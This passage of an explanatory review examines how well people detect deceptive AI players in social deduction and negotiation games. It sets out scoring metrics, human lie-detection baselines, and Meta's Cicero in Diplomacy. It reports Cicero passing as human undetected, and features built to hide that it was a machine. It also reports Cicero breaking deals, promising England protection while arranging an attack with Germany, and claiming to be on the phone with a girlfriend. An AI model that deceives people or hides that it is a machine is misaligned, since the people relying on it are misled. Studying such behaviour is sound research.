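# How well people detect deceptive AI players in social deduction and negotiation games

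## The games, and three things a player may try to detect

Social deduction games and negotiation games reward players for misleading one another. In a social deduction game such as Mafia, Werewolf or Avalon, a few players hide which side they are on while the rest try to expose them. In a negotiation game such as Diplomacy, players make deals that the rules don't require them to keep. Programs built on language models can now join these games and talk with human players in ordinary English. An AI player is a program that plays a game with at least one human. The best known is Cicero, which Meta built for Diplomacy and presented in 2022.

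A person playing with a deceptive AI player may try to tell whether it is a machine, whether one of its messages is a lie, or whether it is secretly on the other side. Researchers have measured all three, but in different games and with different scores, so figures from different studies can rarely be compared directly.

Games suit this research because experimenters can check whether players' guesses are right. In *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024) point out that there is no settled way to measure deception in general, but that a board game limits what people can do, so researchers can compare players' words with their moves. Unlike someone rating a finished transcript, a player can also question a suspect and is put at a disadvantage in the game by a wrong guess.

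### Diplomacy

Diplomacy has seven players, who each run one of the powers of Europe before the First World War: Austria, England, France, Germany, Italy, Russia or Turkey. The map has 34 supply centres, and a power may keep one army or fleet for each centre it holds. Whoever reaches 18 centres wins outright. Most games end earlier, by agreement or at a fixed date, and in tournaments a scoring system then ranks the players (Brown, Dinan and colleagues, 2022, *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*).

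All units are equally strong. An army cannot enter an occupied region unless another unit supports it, and that unit may belong to another player. Players make little progress alone, so they have to talk to each other.

Each turn begins with negotiation, which in the online form of the game happens in private one-to-one chats. Under Wizards of the Coast's *Diplomacy Rules* (2008), players may say anything, and neither conversations nor written agreements bind them. All players then write their orders in secret and reveal them together, so nobody can see whether an ally has kept a promise before committing their own units.

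The same rulebook has an example of how this can harm a player. Russia has an army in Prussia, and the Russian player tells Germany that the army will move out. Germany orders an army from Berlin into Prussia and a fleet from Kiel into Berlin behind it. The Russian player has lied and orders the army to hold, so neither German unit moves.

Players are allowed to lie, but Renegade Game Studios' *Diplomacy Quick Start Rules* (2023) warns that a player who lies consistently will end up without willing allies. A good player will probably tell the truth on most turns and lie only when it brings an advantage. That is one reason to expect few lies among many messages, which makes the lies hard to find and awkward to score.

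### Mafia, Werewolf and Avalon

Mafia, Werewolf and Avalon are hidden-role games, in which an informed minority hides among an uninformed majority. Werewolf is the same game as Mafia, with werewolves and villagers in place of gangsters and townspeople.

*Time to Talk* (Eckhaus, Berger and Stanovsky, 2025) used a simple version of Mafia. Each player secretly receives a role, mafia or bystander, and only the mafia know who is who. All the players discuss whom they suspect and vote one person out each day, and the mafia confer privately and eliminate a bystander each night. The bystanders win if they vote out every mafia player, and the mafia win if they come to outnumber the bystanders. The games had 7 to 12 players, including two mafia members in games of up to 10 and three in larger ones. Other versions of Mafia add special roles, such as a seer who learns one player's side each night.

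Avalon has quests instead of eliminations. The players belong to a Good team or an Evil team, and the Evil players know one another. In each of up to five rounds, the players propose a party for a quest and vote on whether to approve it. The members of an approved party then vote secretly on whether the quest succeeds, and a single vote for failure makes it fail. Good wins after three successful quests and Evil after three failed ones. The full game has characters such as Merlin, a Good player who knows who is Evil and must hide that knowledge. In *Bayesian Social Deduction with Graph-Informed Language Models*, Rahimirad, Gergerli and colleagues (2025) left those characters out and used six players, two of them Evil.

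A failed quest gives players hard evidence, which Mafia seldom does. Rahimirad and colleagues give an example with five players, two of them Evil. A quest by Alice and Bob fails, and so does one by Carol and Dave. Players can then deduce, without reading the chat, that the fifth player, Eve, is Good, because each pair must include one of the two Evil players.

### Three kinds of detection

Machine identification is judging whether another player is a human or an AI. Lie detection is judging whether a particular message is meant to deceive. Role detection is judging which secret side a player belongs to, and it arises only in hidden-role games.

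Experimenters know which players are machines and which role each player holds, so they can score machine identification and role detection directly. Lie detection is harder to score because only the sender knows whether a message was a lie. Wongkamjan and colleagues therefore asked their Diplomacy players to label every message they sent or received. In the same games, the players had a separate task of guessing which opponents were machines.

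A player can get one of the three right and the other two wrong, as an invented game of Mafia shows. Two of the eight players, Robin and Sam, are AIs. Robin is mafia and Sam is a bystander. Dana, a human bystander, decides during the first day that both are machines because their messages are long and carefully punctuated. Robin writes "I'm only a bystander", and Dana believes it. Sam writes the same thing, truthfully, but answers a question about an earlier remark so stiffly that Dana suspects a cover-up, and the players vote Sam out. Dana has correctly identified both machines, but she has also believed a lie, taken a true statement for a lie and misjudged which side each of them was on.

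Lee, another human, notices that Robin keeps steering suspicion away from one player, concludes that the two are partners, and votes against Robin. He is right about Robin's role, but he never wonders whether anyone is a machine, so he doesn't detect the one in the game.

The tasks affect one another. If Lee is sure that Robin is mafia, he also knows that Robin's claim "I'm only a bystander" was false. People may also turn on a player simply for being a machine. In earlier experiments with a version of Diplomacy without talk, a number of players told Brown and colleagues that they had tried to identify the AI in order to attack it. A vote against an AI player in Mafia may therefore reflect a correct reading of its role or dislike of its prose, and the vote count alone doesn't show which.

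### Base rates and scores

A percentage of right answers means little without the chance rate, which is the score a player would get by guessing. The chance rate depends on the question asked and on the base rate, which is the share of players who are AIs or of messages that are lies. In a Mafia game of eight with one AI player, a human who picks one of the other seven at random is right 14% of the time, while one who labels each opponent "human" or "AI" by coin toss is right half the time. In six-player Avalon, a Good player who accuses one of the other five at random picks an Evil one 40% of the time.

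Accuracy is a particularly poor guide to detection skill when lies are rare. Suppose a player receives 100 messages, 5 of them lies. She flags 10 messages as lies and is right about 1 of them. She also correctly leaves 86 true messages unflagged, so her accuracy is 87%. A player who believes every message would be 95% accurate without detecting any lies.

Precision and recall expose the difference. Precision is the share of accusations that are right, here 1 in 10, or 10%. Recall is the share of real cases that the player catches, here 1 in 5, or 20%. The F-score combines them as their harmonic mean:

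F = 2PR/(P + R)

where P is precision and R is recall. For this player it comes to 2 × 0.10 × 0.20 / 0.30, or about 0.13. The harmonic mean stays close to the lower of the two numbers, so nobody gets a high F-score from good recall and dreadful precision.

| Response to 100 messages, 5 of them lies | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | F-score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flags 10 and catches 1 | 87% | 10% | 20% | 0.13 |
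| Believes every message | 95% | undefined (no accusations) | 0% | 0 |
| Calls every message a lie | 5% | 5% | 100% | 0.10 |

Suppose 5 of 100 messages are lies, and a player who tries to detect them catches one. A player who calls every message a lie would get almost as high an F-score. The meaning of a published percentage also depends on its denominator. Dividing the one caught lie by all 100 messages gives 1%, which is neither precision nor recall, and even a perfect lie detector could not score above 5% on that measure.

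For machine identification a constant answer can earn far more, because AI players may fill most of the seats. Let a share p of a player's opponents be AIs, and let the player answer "AI" every time. A share p of these accusations is right, so P = p. No machine escapes, so R = 1. Substituting gives

F = 2p/(1 + p)

A Diplomacy player has six opponents. Calling all of them AIs earns an F-score of 0.67 if three are AIs, 0.80 if four are, and 0.91 if five are. In Mafia, with one AI among seven opponents, the same answer scores only 0.25. Random guessing does no better. If a share p of the opponents are AIs and a player says "AI" with probability q regardless of the evidence, precision is about p and recall is about q. The F-score is then roughly 2pq/(p + q), which rises with q and is highest when the player always says "AI".

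A player with some skill can still have an F-score below this level. With five AIs among six opponents, someone who names four of the machines and never accuses the human scores 0.89, just under the 0.91 of the constant answer. The F-score ignores how many humans the player correctly clears, so it should be reported with other measures when machines are the majority.

The same arithmetic applies to detecting roles. Rahimirad and colleagues treated each vote on an Avalon party as a prediction of whether the party contained an Evil player, and scored those predictions with the F-score. A party of three drawn at random from six players, two of them Evil, would contain at least one Evil player 80% of the time, so rejecting every such party would score 0.89. Players do not choose parties at random, so the figure for a given game will differ, but a high score can come partly from habitual distrust.

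### Lies, broken promises and misleading truths

All of these lie detection scores assume that someone has decided which messages are lies. Under the traditional definition in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008), a person lies when they make a statement to someone else, believe it to be false, and intend the other person to believe it. The definition depends on the speaker's belief rather than the facts, so a player who sincerely warns that France is about to attack has not lied if France stays at home, while one who makes up the warning has lied even if France then attacks.

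A misleading truth falls outside the definition. In the Encyclopedia's example, John asks Mary whether she has seen her former boyfriend Valentino this week. Mary truthfully replies that Valentino has had mononucleosis for the past two weeks, but leaves out that she had a date with him the night before. Some philosophers would still call this a lie. According to Wongkamjan and colleagues, some top Diplomacy players deceive on purpose without ever saying anything untrue, so a player looking for false statements will find none in their messages.

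A broken promise, or broken commitment, is an announced or agreed move that the player then does not make. Researchers can find one by comparing the messages with the final orders, without judging anyone's state of mind, but a broken promise doesn't always show that the player intended to deceive. For example, Germany may agree with England to move to Sweden, then become afraid of France and move to Denmark instead without telling England. Wongkamjan and colleagues count this as a broken commitment, and even as deception in a broad sense, because it leaves England with a false belief, although Germany may have been sincere when making the agreement. They also note the opposite case, in which a player breaks a promise on purpose and afterwards falsely claims to have typed the order wrongly.

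Many lies in Diplomacy are not about promised moves. Peskov and colleagues had players label their own messages in twelve games between humans, and *Should I Trust You?* (2025) sorted the lies from those games into categories. Deceptive statements about moves made up under 1.7% of all messages, while a plain sample of 1,000 messages contained 80 lies, or 8%, so most lies must have been about something else, such as an alliance or what a third player had said. Studies also give players different instructions for labeling deception. Peskov's players marked statements they knew were false and made in order to deceive, while Wongkamjan and colleagues let players mark hedging about an alliance or anything else that felt deceptive.

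Intent is difficult to establish for an AI player. Researchers can ask a human sender whether a message was a lie, and Wongkamjan and colleagues also had humans enter their planned moves before the talking began. Cicero provided no such labels for its own messages, only a log of its plans. Brown and colleagues define Cicero's "intent" as the set of moves that the sender and the recipient would most likely make if the conversation stopped there. Other parts of the program screen messages for their likely effect on the partner's play, but influencing someone's moves is different from wanting that person to believe a falsehood, which the traditional definition requires.

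*AI Deception* (2023) describes Cicero as making a commitment that it never intended to keep. A mismatch between a promise and the orders that follow could come from a planned betrayal, a plan that changed after the message was sent, or a sentence that never matched the plan. A log of the moves Cicero planned when it wrote the message can help separate these cases, but it cannot show whether Cicero had anything like an intention to deceive.

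Studies of AI players therefore rely on broken commitments and on perceived lies, which are messages that the receiver marks as lies, correctly or not. A count of perceived lies measures the receiver's suspicion. Calculating the precision or recall of that suspicion requires an independent way to decide which of the machine's messages were lies.

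## How well players detect lies told by other humans

*It Takes Two to Lie* (Peskov, Cheng and colleagues, 2020) studied twelve Diplomacy games between humans. Players labeled their own lies, and receivers reported whether they believed each message, so the results give a baseline for studies of AI players. In the two games that the paper analyses most closely, players caught about one lie in five.

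Earlier work on Diplomacy had no such record. *Linguistic Harbingers of Betrayal* (2015) describes a game in which Germany and Austria were good allies most of the time. Austria warmly accepts Germany's latest plan, then immediately attacks. The moves show the betrayal, but not when Austria decided on it or whether Germany doubted that last friendly message.

### Twelve games with marked messages

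Peskov and colleagues recruited both top-ranked tournament players and committed beginners from the online Diplomacy community. The average player was a man between 20 and 35 who had played more than fifty games. Before the study, he rated himself better than average at lying and at least average at spotting lies.

Players entered their moves on a website and talked through a chat program. A bot held back each message until the sender had marked it as truthful or as intended to deceive. The receiver then marked it as a truth or a lie. There was no middle option, and a long message that mixed truth with lies counted as a lie.

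Everyone who finished a game got at least $40. The winner got another $24, which the surviving players shared if they agreed on a draw, and the player whose lies were believed most often got $10. The researchers kept the $10 prize small so that nobody would mark every message as a lie to win it. No player marked more than about 20% of their messages as lies.

The twelve games produced 17,289 messages, of which *Should I Trust You?* counts 842, or 4.9%, as lies. Of these lies, 286 were about moves, and small numbers involved pretended loyalty, false excuses or withheld information. More than half fitted none of these categories.

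Receivers suspected lies about as often as senders told them, but the two groups usually marked different messages. In the nine games that Peskov and colleagues used to train their models, senders marked 591 of 13,132 messages as lies and receivers marked 566. Few messages were marked by both, so receivers missed most of the lies.

### Caught lies and believed lies

The two games set aside for testing contained 2,475 messages, of which 207 (8.4%) were lies. Each message falls into one of four cells, depending on what the sender intended and what the receiver believed. The paper gives the counts for lies, while those for truthful messages are calculated from the accuracy and F-score it reports, so rounding could put them off by about one.

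| Outcome | Messages in the two test games | Example from the twelve games |
|---|---|---|
| Caught lie | 42 | A player claims to have sincerely wanted a deal last turn and to have taken silence as a bad sign |
| Believed lie | 165 | "You, sir, are a terrific ally." |
| Doubted truth | about 124 | A player promises to write to nobody else until the two of them have a plan |
| Believed truth | about 2,144 | A player says hello and suggests that the two could probably come to an arrangement |

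Human receivers therefore caught 42 of 207 lies, a recall of 20%. They made about 166 accusations, of which 42 were correct, so precision was 25% and about three in four accusations were wrong. This recall and precision give the F-score of 0.225 that Peskov and colleagues report for human receivers.

Receivers correctly marked 88.3% of all messages, true and false, but the paper wrongly describes this figure as the share of lies that humans spot. A player who believed every message would have scored 91.6%.

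The receivers had some skill at detecting lies. They suspected 20% of the lies but only about 5% of the truthful messages, and calling every message a lie would have earned an F-score of just 0.15. Their main weakness was that they rarely suspected anything. Psychologists call the result the veracity effect, in which people who mostly assume honesty judge true statements well and lies badly. Assuming honesty is reasonable when more than nine messages in ten are true, but a Diplomacy player can lose the game by believing one lie.

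Players detected lies better when the lies were specific. Half of the lies that both the players and the best computer model caught contained the word "support", the game's term for helping another unit. Players could also check claims with each other. The player who received the lie "Don't believe Turkey, I said nothing of the sort" could ask Turkey about it in a separate chat, and did not believe the message. Players were worse at detecting false promises of long-term alliances, long insincere apologies, and false claims that a third country was spreading false information.

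The best model was a neural network that processed each message together with the earlier conversation and the difference in supply centres between the two players. The researchers included that difference because a stronger player may feel freer to lie. The model's F-score on lies was 0.27, above the players' 0.225. The players scored slightly higher on the average of the F-scores for lies and truths, with 0.581 against the model's 0.572.

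The paper also compares which lies the model and the players caught. Of the 207 lies, both caught 10, the players alone caught 32, the model alone caught 28, and both missed 137. These counts are hard to reconcile with the model's score of 0.27 because, combined with the 2,055 messages that both classified correctly, they imply an F-score of at most about 0.22. The model and the players were probably about equally bad at the task, and often caught different lies.

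Banerjee, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs are Superior Feedback Providers*, returned to one of the test games and scored lie detection on the 915 messages sent to or from its winner. The human receivers had an F-score of 0.247 on lies, compared with 0.318 for the 2020 model. GPT-4 reached about 0.30 when it used its own written feedback to revise another model's guesses. These tests were run in 2023 and don't cover newer models. Later detectors, such as the one in *Should I Trust You?*, can also estimate what each side would gain from a proposed move.

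### What the marks record and what they miss

The sender's marks record what they intended, and the receiver's marks record what they believed, at about the time of the message. An outside reader could only guess at these. The marks also distinguish lies from promises that the sender meant to keep but later broke. Wongkamjan and colleagues later used the same method in games with Cicero.

The way a receiver marks a message can still be a poor guide to what the receiver thought of it. Peskov and colleagues published a long conversation between an expert playing Italy and a first-time Diplomacy player playing Germany. Italy marked about fifty of its messages to Germany as lies. Germany marked only one of those messages as a lie, the one in which Italy gave its word that it didn't know England's plans and hadn't asked about them.

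Yet Germany was far more suspicious than that single mark suggests. When Italy wrote that it had sincerely thought of the two as partners, Germany marked the message as true, but then accused Italy in its reply of leaking secrets to England and making up a story about it. Germany later revealed that England had been forwarding Italy's most incriminating messages, so Germany had known that Italy was passing on its moves. Perhaps Germany distrusted Italy in general but believed that sentence, or perhaps it marked messages as true out of habit. If other players did the same, they were not really fooled by some of the 165 "believed lies" in the test games.

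Some "lie" marks were equally unreliable. When Italy told Germany "You are my favorite", Germany marked it as a lie and explained that Austria was clearly the favourite. Italy had marked the compliment as true, so Germany's teasing counts as disbelief of a true statement. Earlier, Germany had joked about being away brewing lager. Italy said it would take the joke literally and give it a thumbs down, though it did not think Germany had meant to deceive. In the published transcript, the "lie" mark appears beside Germany's next message, a truthful offer to attack Austria together.

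Receivers also left some messages unmarked. The bot made senders mark each message before delivering it, but receivers could skip the question, and the University of Maryland's *Diplomacy* dataset has a separate label for messages the receiver didn't mark. In its sample conversation, the unmarked message is Russia's apology for attacking Turkey, which by then had no supply centres left. That missing mark is harmless, but missing marks could bias the results if receivers tended to skip messages they were unsure about.

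The marks on individual messages also do not record later changes of mind. If a sender means a promise but later breaks it, the message is still correctly marked as true, although it misled the receiver. A receiver who grows suspicious hours after reading a message has already marked it as believed. Peskov and colleagues also asked players after each game who had betrayed whom. The answers can reflect these changes of mind, but they concern whole relationships, so they cannot be used to correct the marks on individual messages.

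Finally, asking players to judge whether each message is a lie may make them more suspicious than usual, and the prize for successful lies may encourage more lying. Players even talked about the marks, as when Germany answered one of Italy's jokes with "Marked as true". The researchers report no comparison games without marking, so the size of any effect is unknown. If the question did make players more suspicious, people in ordinary games probably catch even fewer lies but also doubt fewer true messages.

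### Role detection in human Mafia

Diplomacy players must judge each message separately because anyone may lie to anyone at any time. In Mafia, the deceivers keep their role for the whole game, so innocent players can judge a player by everything that player has said and done.

For *Putting the Con in Context*, Ibraheem, Zhou and DeNero (2022) recruited 460 people in the United States through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a site for small paid tasks. Their final data cover 44 text-only games with 421 players (87 mafia and 334 bystanders). A typical game had ten players, including two mafia. Everyone watched an instructional video, passed a quiz on the rules and played under a false name.

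Play began at night, when the mafia had one minute to choose a victim. The survivors then had two and a half minutes to talk before a public vote, and afterward they learned the role of the player they had voted out. The mafia won if they equaled the bystanders in number.

The mafia lied in ways that were hard to disprove. Some said it was too early to tell who was guilty, although they knew everyone's role. One said a bystander seemed rather casual about life and death, and another invented a motive for a killing and attributed it to an innocent player.

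Ibraheem and colleagues recorded the votes but do not report how often they picked a mafia member. The mafia won twice as often as the bystanders, so the bystanders won about a third of the games. If a ten-player group with two mafia drew lots each day instead of voting, the first draw, after one death in the night, would pick a mafia member 2 times in 9, or 22% of the time. Across all possible games, the bystanders would win about 30% of the time.

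The real bystanders therefore seem to have done little better than chance. Their own judgement may have been somewhat better than the vote results, because the mafia also voted and had reason to vote against bystanders. Many bystanders also took no part in the discussion, making up 69 of the 72 players who never wrote a message. These were short games between paid strangers, and experienced groups who know one another might do much better.

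The researchers also tested how much a computer could infer about roles from the daytime chat alone. Their simplest classifier used only a player's own messages. A better one used GPT-2, an early language model, to estimate how likely each message would be if its writer were mafia or a bystander, given the conversation so far. It then combined the estimates with Bayes' rule:

P(mafia | chat) ∝ P(mafia) × ∏ P(messageᵢ | earlier chat, mafia)

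The program multiplies the probabilities of all the player's messages, does the same for the role of bystander, and compares the two results.

The test covered five games, with 10 mafia members among the 39 players who had spoken. For each classifier, the 10 players ranked most suspicious counted as its mafia predictions. The GPT-2 classifier got 5 of the 10 right, for an F-score of 0.50 on the mafia. Another model, which also used the surrounding conversation, did equally well. The simplest classifier scored 0.40, and random guessing scored 0.26.

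The best accuracy was 74%, the same as a program would score by calling all 39 players bystanders. The chat does contain evidence about roles, but the size of the advantage is uncertain with such a small sample. The classifiers also had an easier task than the players because they had the daytime chat from the whole game, while a bystander has to vote after a few minutes of talk.

Ibraheem and colleagues labeled features by hand in five of the training games to see what the GPT-2 model might be using. Mafia members referred to other players about twice as often as bystanders did (2.00 times per player against 1.06) and talked about eliminating someone twice as often (1.30 against 0.65). Only bystanders expressed confusion in these games. Such habits are weak evidence, because honest players trying hard to find the mafia also name and accuse people. In one test game, the model gave its highest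 suspicion score, 0.98, to a bystander who had done this.

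## Cicero among Diplomacy players who had not been told

Between 19 August and 13 October 2022, Meta entered Cicero in 40 games of an online Diplomacy league without telling the other players that they were facing a machine. Brown and colleagues concluded that Cicero had "passed as a human player". No opponent called it an AI during a game, but nobody asked them what they thought, so these games are weak evidence of how well people can detect a machine.

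### Forty games in a fast league

The league used the website webDiplomacy.net, which hid usernames during play. Players had five minutes to negotiate each turn, so that a game could finish within two hours. Cicero sent 5,277 messages over 72 hours of play.

Cicero averaged 25.8% of the score per game, against 12.4% for its 82 opponents. An even split among the seven players in a game would give each 14.3%. A player who won outright took the whole score. Otherwise, the players split it in proportion to the square of the number of supply centres each held at the end. Cicero ranked second among the 19 players with at least five games, and won an eight-game tournament within the league.

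A high score doesn't show that Cicero's messages fooled anyone, because a program can beat people at Diplomacy without sending any messages. *Human-Level Performance in No-Press Diplomacy via Equilibrium Search* (Gray, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) reports that an earlier program, SearchBot, had an average score of 26.6% over 116 anonymous games on the same site, in a version of Diplomacy without talk. The opponents and rules differed, so the two scores don't show which program was better.

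Talking probably helped Cicero. In simulated games against six programs that imitated human players, its average score was 32.0% with messages and 13.7% without them. The programs responded to the number of messages they received and hardly at all to their content, so the simulation can't show how persuasive Cicero was to people.

WebDiplomacy tells its users that the site takes part in AI research and that some game modes include AI players, but nobody told the league players that Cicero was in their games. Brown and colleagues give two reasons. They wanted to see how well Cicero could pass as a human in a blind test, and they thought disclosure would make it harder to measure how well it played, because they expected players who knew about the machine to look for it and treat it differently.

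In the researchers' earlier games, which did not allow players to talk, people tried to identify the AI from the moves alone and often could not tell it from the humans. Nobody reported how often they guessed correctly.

It is also unclear which games these were. Brown and colleagues cite *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* (2021), but in its main results humans play the program only in a two-player version, where nobody has to guess which opponent is the machine. The remarks may come from a tournament described in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2022). The tournament had 62 human participants and 200 games, each with one bot and six humans, all anonymous.

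After the league games, the researchers told everyone who had played with Cicero that it was an AI. They asked the players for consent to publish the conversations and gave them a way to contact the research team. They do not report asking whether anyone had suspected that Cicero was an AI.

### From a plan to a message

Cicero combined a language model with a program that planned moves. To write a message, it predicted what the other players would do, chose moves for itself and the recipient, generated text to fit those moves, and filtered the result.

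The predictions started from a model trained on human games. Given the board and Cicero's conversation with a player, the model estimated what a person in that player's position would do. A planning algorithm called piKL then adjusted the estimate, because people don't always do what they say. It assumed that each player i tries to maximise

U = u(πᵢ, π₋ᵢ) − λ · D(πᵢ ‖ τᵢ)

Here πᵢ is the player's policy, the probability of each possible set of orders, and π₋ᵢ denotes the other players' policies. The player's expected score is u, and τᵢ is the policy the human-imitation model predicts. The Kullback-Leibler divergence D measures how far πᵢ departs from τᵢ. The smaller λ is, the further the prediction shifts from ordinary human behaviour towards whatever would benefit the player most.

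Cicero therefore had no separate lie detector during play. If England promised to withdraw a fleet, the human-imitation model assigned withdrawal a higher probability, but piKL could still predict an attack if attacking would be much better for England.

Cicero next chose the orders that would do best against these predictions, with a small bonus for orders that fitted its conversations. It also chose orders for the player it was writing to, picking the ones that would help Cicero most from those that the player seemed likely to give and that a human might plausibly discuss. The two sets of orders, with a short forecast of later moves, made up the "intent" of the message.

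A language model with 2.7 billion parameters then wrote the text based on the intent, the board, recent orders and earlier messages. If the intent was for Cicero to enter Bulgaria with the recipient's help, the model might write "Could you support me into BUL in return?"

The language model that wrote Cicero's messages learned from 40,408 human games containing almost 13 million messages. The game records include what players wrote and did, but not what they were planning when they wrote each message. The researchers therefore trained a second model to label each message with the moves it implied. They excluded the 5% of turns that looked most dishonest from the second model's training data, based on an estimate of how likely someone was to complain on the next turn with a message such as "you lied to me last turn". The language model still learned from human lies, each labeled with the moves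 that the words implied.

Finally, Cicero filtered its draft messages. Sixteen classifiers screened for nonsense and rejected about 53% of drafts in the league games. Another filter removed messages that made Cicero's planned orders seem less likely, and in a test it caught 65% of messages that contradicted the plan. When the choice of message could noticeably affect its expected score, Cicero compared eight drafts and discarded the three with the worst predicted effect on the recipient's play.

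Some safeguards also removed clues that could have exposed Cicero as a machine. The language model often made up details about its personal life or previous games, because human players talk about such things. The researchers blocked about 100 words and phrases to reduce this, including "timezone" and "internet". Because an unnatural rhythm of messages could also give Cicero away, they trained a model on human games to help decide whether to write to each player. Cicero waited at least 15 seconds before sending a message.

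### How an accurate message can mislead

Most of Cicero's messages matched its plan when it sent them. Two expert Diplomacy players on the research team judged that 93% of messages in 126 test situations were consistent with the plan, even before filtering. But Cicero computed a new plan every time it sent or received a message, and at the end of the turn it played the latest one.

Suppose Cicero, playing France, tells England in the first minute that the French fleet will leave the English Channel. The message is accurate because Cicero currently plans to withdraw the fleet. In the fourth minute, Germany offers to help attack England, and Cicero computes a new plan in which the fleet attacks London. Nothing requires Cicero to correct its earlier message, and the filter that compares drafts by their effect on Cicero's score may remove a draft that would warn England. England then enters its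 orders based on the outdated message.

The bonus for orders that fitted the conversation was too small to prevent this. Cicero chose the orders a with the highest value of

u(a) + 0.003 · ln τ(a)

where u(a) is its expected share of the score and τ(a) is the probability that a human would give those orders after the same conversations. Suppose a human would be 100 times as likely to keep the promise as to attack. Keeping it then earns a bonus of 0.003 × ln 100, or about 0.014. Cicero would still attack if that raised its expected share of the final score by more than about 1.4 percentage points. It also did not model how its messages would affect its relationship with a player over the rest of the game, so it could underestimate the cost of losing an ally's trust.

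Cicero's promises about later turns were based on even less planning. The planner chose only the orders for the current turn, while a model that imitated humans supplied the moves for future ones. A promise of help next year therefore reflected what a person might plan at that point. Cicero kept no separate list of its commitments, so the promise could influence later orders only through the conversation history.

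Cicero could also send incompatible messages to different players. The researchers ran its conversation with each opponent on a separate machine so that it could reply quickly enough in the league. These machines worked independently, so a message to England and one to Germany could be based on plans computed at different moments.

### What no accusations can show

Brown and colleagues found no message sent during the 40 games suggesting that a player believed an AI was playing. After one game, a player wrote in the chat that one of Cicero's accounts might be a bot, but this did not lead other league players to identify it as one. News coverage made the result sound more definite. Gizmodo headlined its article *Meta’s ‘Cicero’ AI Trounced Humans at Diplomacy Without Revealing Its True Identity*, though the article explains that the claim rests on the absence of such messages during play.

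That absence shows only that nobody voiced a suspicion in the game chat. Some players could have wondered about Cicero and kept quiet, perhaps because they had no time to discuss it or no ally to tell. Others may have thought that an opponent wrote oddly without considering that it might be a machine. The one player who did speak up shows that at least one of the 82 was suspicious, but the true number could be much higher.

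The players also had little text to judge. Cicero had six opponents in each of 40 games and sent each of them about 22 messages per game on average. They read these while negotiating with up to five other people and preparing their own orders. Brown and colleagues suspect that time pressure kept Cicero's mistakes from attracting more attention, and point out that humans sometimes make similar ones. They expect games with longer negotiations to be harder for such a program.

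The players had no particular reason to look for an AI. Someone who expects six human opponents may attribute a contradictory message to haste, while someone who knows that one opponent is an AI may treat it as a clue. The covert deployment tested whether Cicero's behaviour was strange enough to make players suspect an AI without prompting, not how well people can detect an AI once they suspect one is playing.

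Of Cicero's 82 opponents, 37 met it in only one game and 18 met it in five or more, including two who met it in eleven, according to the list of results. The frequent opponents might have noticed habits that a first-time opponent would miss, although hidden usernames made it hard to connect one game with the next.

There is some reason to think that few players recognised Cicero. Players were hostile to the AI in the games without talk, so some of those who identified Cicero would probably have told their allies and organised an attack. That would have left messages in the logs and probably lowered Cicero's score.

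People's cooperation with Cicero is harder to interpret. Per game, Cicero gave or received support for 2.6 moves that went ahead, compared with 3.5 for the human players. People may have been a little wary of it, or it may have been worse at arranging joint moves.

None of this gives a detection rate, which would require players to judge every opponent. Wongkamjan and colleagues later collected such judgements from players who knew machines were taking part.

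### Broken deals and an invented girlfriend

Meta presented Cicero as an honest player. Brown and colleagues wrote that they had made it "largely honest and helpful" to the people it talked to, and Lewis, one of its developers, said in 2022 that it would "never intentionally backstab" its allies. Park, Goldstein and colleagues examined transcripts of Cicero's games and argued in *AI Deception* that both claims were false.

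In their most serious example, Cicero played France and agreed with Germany to invade the North Sea. Cicero then told England that it would defend England if anyone invaded there. Once England was convinced, Cicero told Germany that they were ready to attack. Cicero won the game with more than twice as many territories as the runner-up.

Park and colleagues call this premeditated deception. They argue that Cicero can't merely have changed its plan, because it arranged the attack with Germany before it offered England protection. The order of the messages makes an innocent explanation less likely but doesn't rule it out, because Cicero recomputed its plan after every message and handled the two conversations on separate machines. Its plan could have changed when it wrote to England and changed back afterwards, or the promise could have been one of the contradictory messages that the filter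 missed.

If Cicero was planning to attack when it wrote to England, the message contradicted its own plan, which is the closest any of these cases comes to a human lie. To be a lie in the traditional sense, Cicero must also have intended England to believe the message. Cicero screened its messages for their effect on moves, but that does not establish this intent.

Park and colleagues avoid the problem with a broader definition. They count a system's behavior as deception if it systematically produces false beliefs in others to achieve some outcome other than telling the truth, whether or not the system has beliefs or goals of its own. The North Sea promise fits that definition well if it is part of a regular pattern, and they present several other cases as evidence of such a pattern.

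In the same game, Cicero agreed with England to keep an area free of military units, then soon proposed to Germany a joint attack on England. Cicero broke its commitment, but it could have changed its plan after making the agreement without having lied at the time.

In another game, Cicero played Austria and attacked Russia despite a non-aggression agreement. When Russia asked why Austria had "stabbed" it, the players' usual word for betraying an ally, Cicero answered that it had expected Russia to make easy gains in Turkey and then turn on Austria. A human who made up that excuse would be lying. Cicero's planner may have predicted an attack by Russia, but the language model was poor at explaining the reasons for Cicero's moves, so the answer may have imitated what human players write in such situations. It's impossible to tell from the transcript alone whether the explanation was false.

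In the remaining case, Cicero made a false statement about itself rather than about its moves. Its computers stopped working for ten minutes, and when it returned, a human player asked where it had been. Cicero wrote that it was on the phone with its girlfriend. Park and colleagues call this a bald-faced lie that may have made the other player trust Cicero more by making it seem human.

Cicero's design suggests that it did not plan the message about a girlfriend, since its plans covered only orders on the board. The language model had learned from people who explain their absences this way, and the list of blocked phrases failed to stop the message. The message is probably not a lie under the traditional definition, because there is no sign that Cicero internally represented the claim as false or aimed to make the player believe it. It could still mislead the player about whether Cicero was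 human, at a time when a long unexplained silence might have raised that question.

Meta's statements about honesty predate this analysis and do not address the individual cases. Brown and colleagues had already acknowledged that Cicero occasionally sent messages that contradicted its plans. Cicero replanned often, which could explain some of the broken deals without any intention to betray and would fit Lewis's narrow claim. But this is a poor defence of the broader claim that Cicero was honest, since an ally who relies on an outdated promise suffers the same loss whether or not Cicero intended to betray them.

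Park and colleagues say little about what Cicero's targets noticed. England believed the promise about the North Sea, and Park and colleagues report no later reaction from that player. The player who asked about the ten-minute absence had noticed something odd, but they do not say whether the answer satisfied that player. Russia is the only player they quote reacting to a betrayal, and Russia complained after the attack had already revealed it. Russia called Austria a threat to everyone and asked for its reasons, as one might ask a human opponent, and did not suggest that Austria might be a machine.

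## Diplomacy players who knew that machines were playing

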